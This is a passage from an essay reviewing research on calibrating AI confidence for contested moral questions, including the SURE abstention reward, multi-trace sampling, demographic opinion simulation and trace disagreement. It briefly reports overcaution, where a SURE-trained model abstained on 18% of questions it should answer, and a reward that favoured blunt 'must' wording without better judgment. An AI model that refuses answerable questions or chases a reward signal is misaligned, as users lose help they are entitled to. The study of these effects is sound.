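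A different extension trains a model to give several answers in one response, each with its own confidence. In an example from *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026), a model diagnosing a feverish patient who is coughing up blood gives tuberculosis 40%, pneumonia 30% and bronchitis 30%. This format would suit the footbridge case, because a user would see both verdicts. On medical diagnosis, three answers in one response took 510 tokens, compared with 1,378 for three separate responses from a model trained with single-answer RLCR, but the leading diagnosis was right 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model. The leading answer did not lose accuracy on questions with missing paragraphs or on programming.

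### What label would a moral question have?

All of these rewards need a value for $z$, so a developer who used them on contested moral questions would have to supply a label even when, for example, 60% of people think an act is wrong and 40% think it is permissible.

If the label is the majority verdict, the answer "wrong" is always scored as correct. The penalty is 0.16 for stating 60% confidence in that answer, 0.0025 for stating 95%, and zero for stating 100%. A reward designed to prevent overconfidence would then train the model to be overconfident, at least wherever it can tell which side the majority is on.

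*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) shows the same problem in evaluation. It uses pairs of sentences for which 100 people each judged how the second related to the first. An ideal predictor that reported the exact human split always gave the majority's answer the highest probability, so it was 100% accurate, but its confidence was lower because people disagreed. Its expected calibration error was 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of a real model that often got the split wrong.

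They propose comparing the whole distributions instead, by taking half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's shares and the human shares. A model that answers 95/5 where people split 60/40 is off by 0.35. The choice of measure matters in practice. A standard adjustment to the real model's probabilities cut its calibration error from 0.14 to 0.03, but reduced its average distance from the human split only from 0.26 to 0.22.

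A developer could train on the distribution by using a randomly chosen person's verdict as the label each time. The best confidence in "wrong" would then be 60%. But this number is a forecast of how many people agree, which differs from the probability that the act is wrong, as the earlier calculation with 100 people showed. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) criticizes earlier research for confusing the two.

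Answers would be clearer if the model reported its verdict and its estimate of public disagreement separately. Surveys could provide labels for the estimate, but they would need many judgments per question and a definition of whose judgments count.

*Crowd-Calibrator* (2024) uses human disagreement to decide when a model should abstain. It estimates how a crowd would answer and has the model abstain if its own distribution of answers is too far from that estimate. But if people split 50/50 and the model does too, the distance is zero, so the model gives a verdict in the kind of case that most needs a caveat. One version of the method adds the model's own uncertainty to the distance score to catch such cases.

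### Rewarding good arguments

When a moral question has no labeled correct answer, training can also reward the argument instead of the verdict. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) tried this in *Consistency Is Not Validity* with a small Gemma model and 156 dilemmas from classic novels. The model wrote eight arguments for each prompt and compared them in pairs, and training rewarded the ones it judged better.

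Training made the model's advice much blunter. The share of hedged or indirect answers to everyday requests for advice fell from 25.5% to 6.2% when the model scored its own answers, but by only 10.6 percentage points when a larger model scored the same answers. The reward most favoured "must", "should" and similar words.

The model hedged less even though its judgment hadn't improved. Its accuracy at identifying the morals of fables fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. It also accepted the assumptions in users' questions slightly more often. When the two people in a conflict each told it their side, it sided with both about 44% of the time, almost as often as before.

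The model's verdicts did become more consistent. On ambiguous dilemmas, reversing the order of the options changed 6.6% of verdicts, down from 14.3%, so a developer who tested only consistency would have seen an improvement.

The researchers got even more consistent verdicts from the original model by putting four worked examples in the prompt, which requires no training. But of 587 easy cases, on which people agree, the model wrongly called 32 irresolvable with the examples, compared with 5 without them.

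### Rewarding a model for stopping

Reasoning models often notice that a question lacks necessary information and then keep trying to answer it. In the models that Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) tested in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, the first mention of missing information came within about the first quarter of the trace. Their reward, called SURE, penalizes what comes afterwards:

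$$r = 0.5 + 0.5\,\text{acc} - 0.5\,\frac{n - k}{n}$$

Here acc is 1 for a right answer or an appropriate abstention and 0 otherwise, $n$ is the number of sentences in the trace, and $k$ is the position of the first sentence that mentions missing information. If that is the tenth sentence and the model correctly abstains, it earns 0.63 for a 40-sentence trace and 0.92 for a 12-sentence trace.

One paper reports training four models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, on AbstentionBench and on school mathematics problems with a number removed. Abstention improved by an average of 14.7% according to the abstract and 17.5 points according to the results section. Reasoning traces became 44% shorter, and accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 points.

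It would be easy to conclude that shorter reasoning makes models more willing to abstain, but another of the paper's experiments suggests otherwise. The researchers also trained the models with a reward for accuracy alone, which still counted an appropriate abstention as correct. Traces on unanswerable questions stayed nearly as long as before (1,170 tokens, compared with 1,261), and the 4-billion-parameter models abstained even more often than with SURE on AbstentionBench:

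| Reward | Abstention, subjective or false premise | Abstention, other unanswerable questions | Accuracy, answerable questions in the subjective or false-premise sets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original models) | 46% | 69% | 64% |
| SURE | 61% | 77% | 66% |
| Accuracy only | 73% | 85% | 56% |

The gain in abstention therefore seems to come mostly from training on examples where abstaining is correct. Penalizing redundant reasoning saved tokens and helped the models keep answering questions they should answer.

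We can't tell whether the models improved on subjective questions, because the paper combines them with questions that have false premises. The two kinds together make up only about 85 of the 500 AbstentionBench test questions, and the whole gain could come from the false-premise questions. The efficiency penalty also does little in the footbridge case, where no information is missing. If a trace never mentions missing information, the penalty is zero, and the reward depends only on whether the question is labeled for abstention.

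SURE needs a second model to judge the traces during training, which increased the compute used to train one of the models from 302 to 356 GPU hours. It can also make a model too cautious. In a separate test, a Qwen model trained with SURE abstained on 18% of the questions it should have answered.

### Running several traces

At inference, a system can run the same question several times and report how the verdicts split. In the earlier invented example, 60 of 100 traces about the footbridge ended in "permissible" and 40 in "impermissible", each with 95% confidence. A user who saw the 60/40 split would know not to rely on the 95% figure.

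Researchers more often combine the answers by voting, which again hides how they split. Damani and colleagues found that voting over more responses improved accuracy on seven sets of factual, scientific and mathematical questions, especially when they weighted each vote by the response's stated confidence. In the footbridge case, nobody can check whether the winning verdict is right, so the split is more informative than the verdict.

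Repeated runs also allow a check that doesn't require knowing the right answer. If only one of several answers can be right, the model's average confidences in them should add up to at most 100%. In the footbridge example they add up to 190%. Damani and colleagues applied this check to factual questions. The RLCR model's totals were close to 100% on the kind of question it had trained on. On other kinds they exceeded 100%, but by less than the ordinary RLVR model's. The same check would work on moral verdicts.

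A version that uses less compute keeps one answer and averages several assessments of it. This improved calibration only modestly, because the assessments mostly agreed. It also can't show when another reasoning trace would have reached the opposite verdict.

Running many traces takes a lot of computation. At the average length in Madur's experiment, ten runs of Qwen3.5-397B would use about 26,000 thinking tokens and still give only a rough estimate. If 60% of a model's verdicts are "permissible" in the long run, a set of ten runs will contain between four and eight such verdicts about 90% of the time.

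A more serious problem is that some models' answers hardly vary between runs. If all 15 runs agree, as GPT-4.1's did on most of the Reddit conflicts, their agreement could look like a consensus even though they all come from one model.

### Estimating what a population thinks

If a model's own verdicts don't vary as people's do, a system can try to simulate the people. Dynamic Moral Profiling does this with values taken from human comments. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, use no opinion data at all, only public statistics about who lives in a country. Their method has five steps:

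1. A model chooses which characteristics matter for the question. Age and gender always count, and it can add education, religion and ethnicity.
2. The system lists the possible combinations, such as older religious women with a university degree, and removes implausible ones.
3. A model writes several different perspectives for each group, because people in the same group disagree.
4. A model predicts a distribution of answers from each perspective.
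5. The system averages the distributions within each group and then across groups.

Wu and colleagues tested this on 2,088 survey questions about politics, society and values, with answers from 131 countries. Across four open models, the predictions were 8.4% to 26.4% closer to the real distributions of answers than those of Modular Pluralism, an earlier method that combines models trained on texts from different communities.

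The predictions were still fairly far from the survey results. The average Jensen–Shannon distance (the square root of the divergence) between them was between 0.27 and 0.29 on the full set of questions. With base-2 logarithms, a distance of 0.27 is about the gap between an 80/20 split and a 50/50 split.

Simply asking the four small models to reason through several viewpoints did not help them predict how much people disagree. On the full set, three models made worse predictions than with a direct prompt, and the fourth model's predictions hardly changed.

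The method's gains came mainly from questions where no answer had more than 60% support, and its predictions remained concentrated when one answer dominated. It should therefore be less likely to present settled questions as open than a general instruction to hedge would be.

The weights are harder to justify. Counting every group equally matched the surveys slightly better than weighting groups by population. Wu and colleagues found that predictions tended to be worse for larger groups, which may explain this. The population weights are also rough, because they are calculated as if characteristics were independent. If half of a country is under 40 and 40% is religious, the method counts 20% as both, even if few young people there are religious.

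The method took about as long as Modular Pluralism on the full set and three times as long on a smaller set of health questions. Stereotyping is the larger danger, because a model invents both the people and their opinions and may discard a real minority group as implausible. Wu and colleagues warn that the estimates shouldn't replace surveys or consultation with the people affected.

Even a perfect estimate would only show how many people hold a view. If 80% of a country opposed equal rights for a minority, an answer that reported 80% confidence in their position would confuse popularity with justification.

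### Disagreement between traces as a signal

A split between traces doesn't show why their verdicts differ. Two traces about the footbridge might both compare saving five lives with using a man as a means, but end in opposite verdicts. Or one might include doubts that his body would stop the trolley, while the other focuses on his rights. More facts could help with the second kind of disagreement but probably not the first.

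Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient*, propose using this difference to decide what a system should do next. They measure how similar the traces are in meaning and whether the verdicts agree, which gives four combinations. They had five copies of a model decide whether to keep or remove each of 600 social media posts, then checked the combinations against human disagreement on the same posts.

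| Traces | Verdicts | Proposed action | Posts | Human disagreement (0 to 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Different | Agree | Accept, and keep the different explanations | 118 | 0.351 |
| Similar | Agree | Accept automatically | 24 | 0.638 |
| Different | Disagree | Seek more context | 382 | 0.751 |
| Similar | Disagree | Pass to a human | 76 | 0.782 |

Wawer and Chudziak treat similar reasoning with different verdicts as the best sign of a conflict of values. But human disagreement was only 0.03 higher on posts with this pattern than on posts where both the reasoning and the verdicts differed. Most of the useful information seems to come from whether the verdicts agree. People also disagreed quite a lot on the posts that the system would accept automatically, although there were only 24 such posts.

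The combinations were somewhat better at finding posts that divided people than a measure based only on how different the traces were. Their F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was 0.548, compared with 0.503 for that measure and 0.401 for random guessing. But this doesn't test the rule for passing cases to a human, because the system must have flagged many more posts than the 76 with similar traces and different verdicts. It found 84.5% of the most divisive posts, which would be about 170 posts if the most divisive made up a third of the sample, as the random baseline suggests.

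The copies were also told to take particular perspectives, such as preventing harm or protecting free expression. These instructions caused some of their disagreement, and copies with other instructions might have disagreed about different posts. Each decision requires five traces, and a person has to review any case the system passes on.

The proposed actions are untested, and they rely on a moderator being available. In a private conversation, the user takes over instead. A system could tell the user that its traces gave the same facts about the footbridge case but different answers on whether saving four more lives justifies using someone as a means, which the user has to decide.
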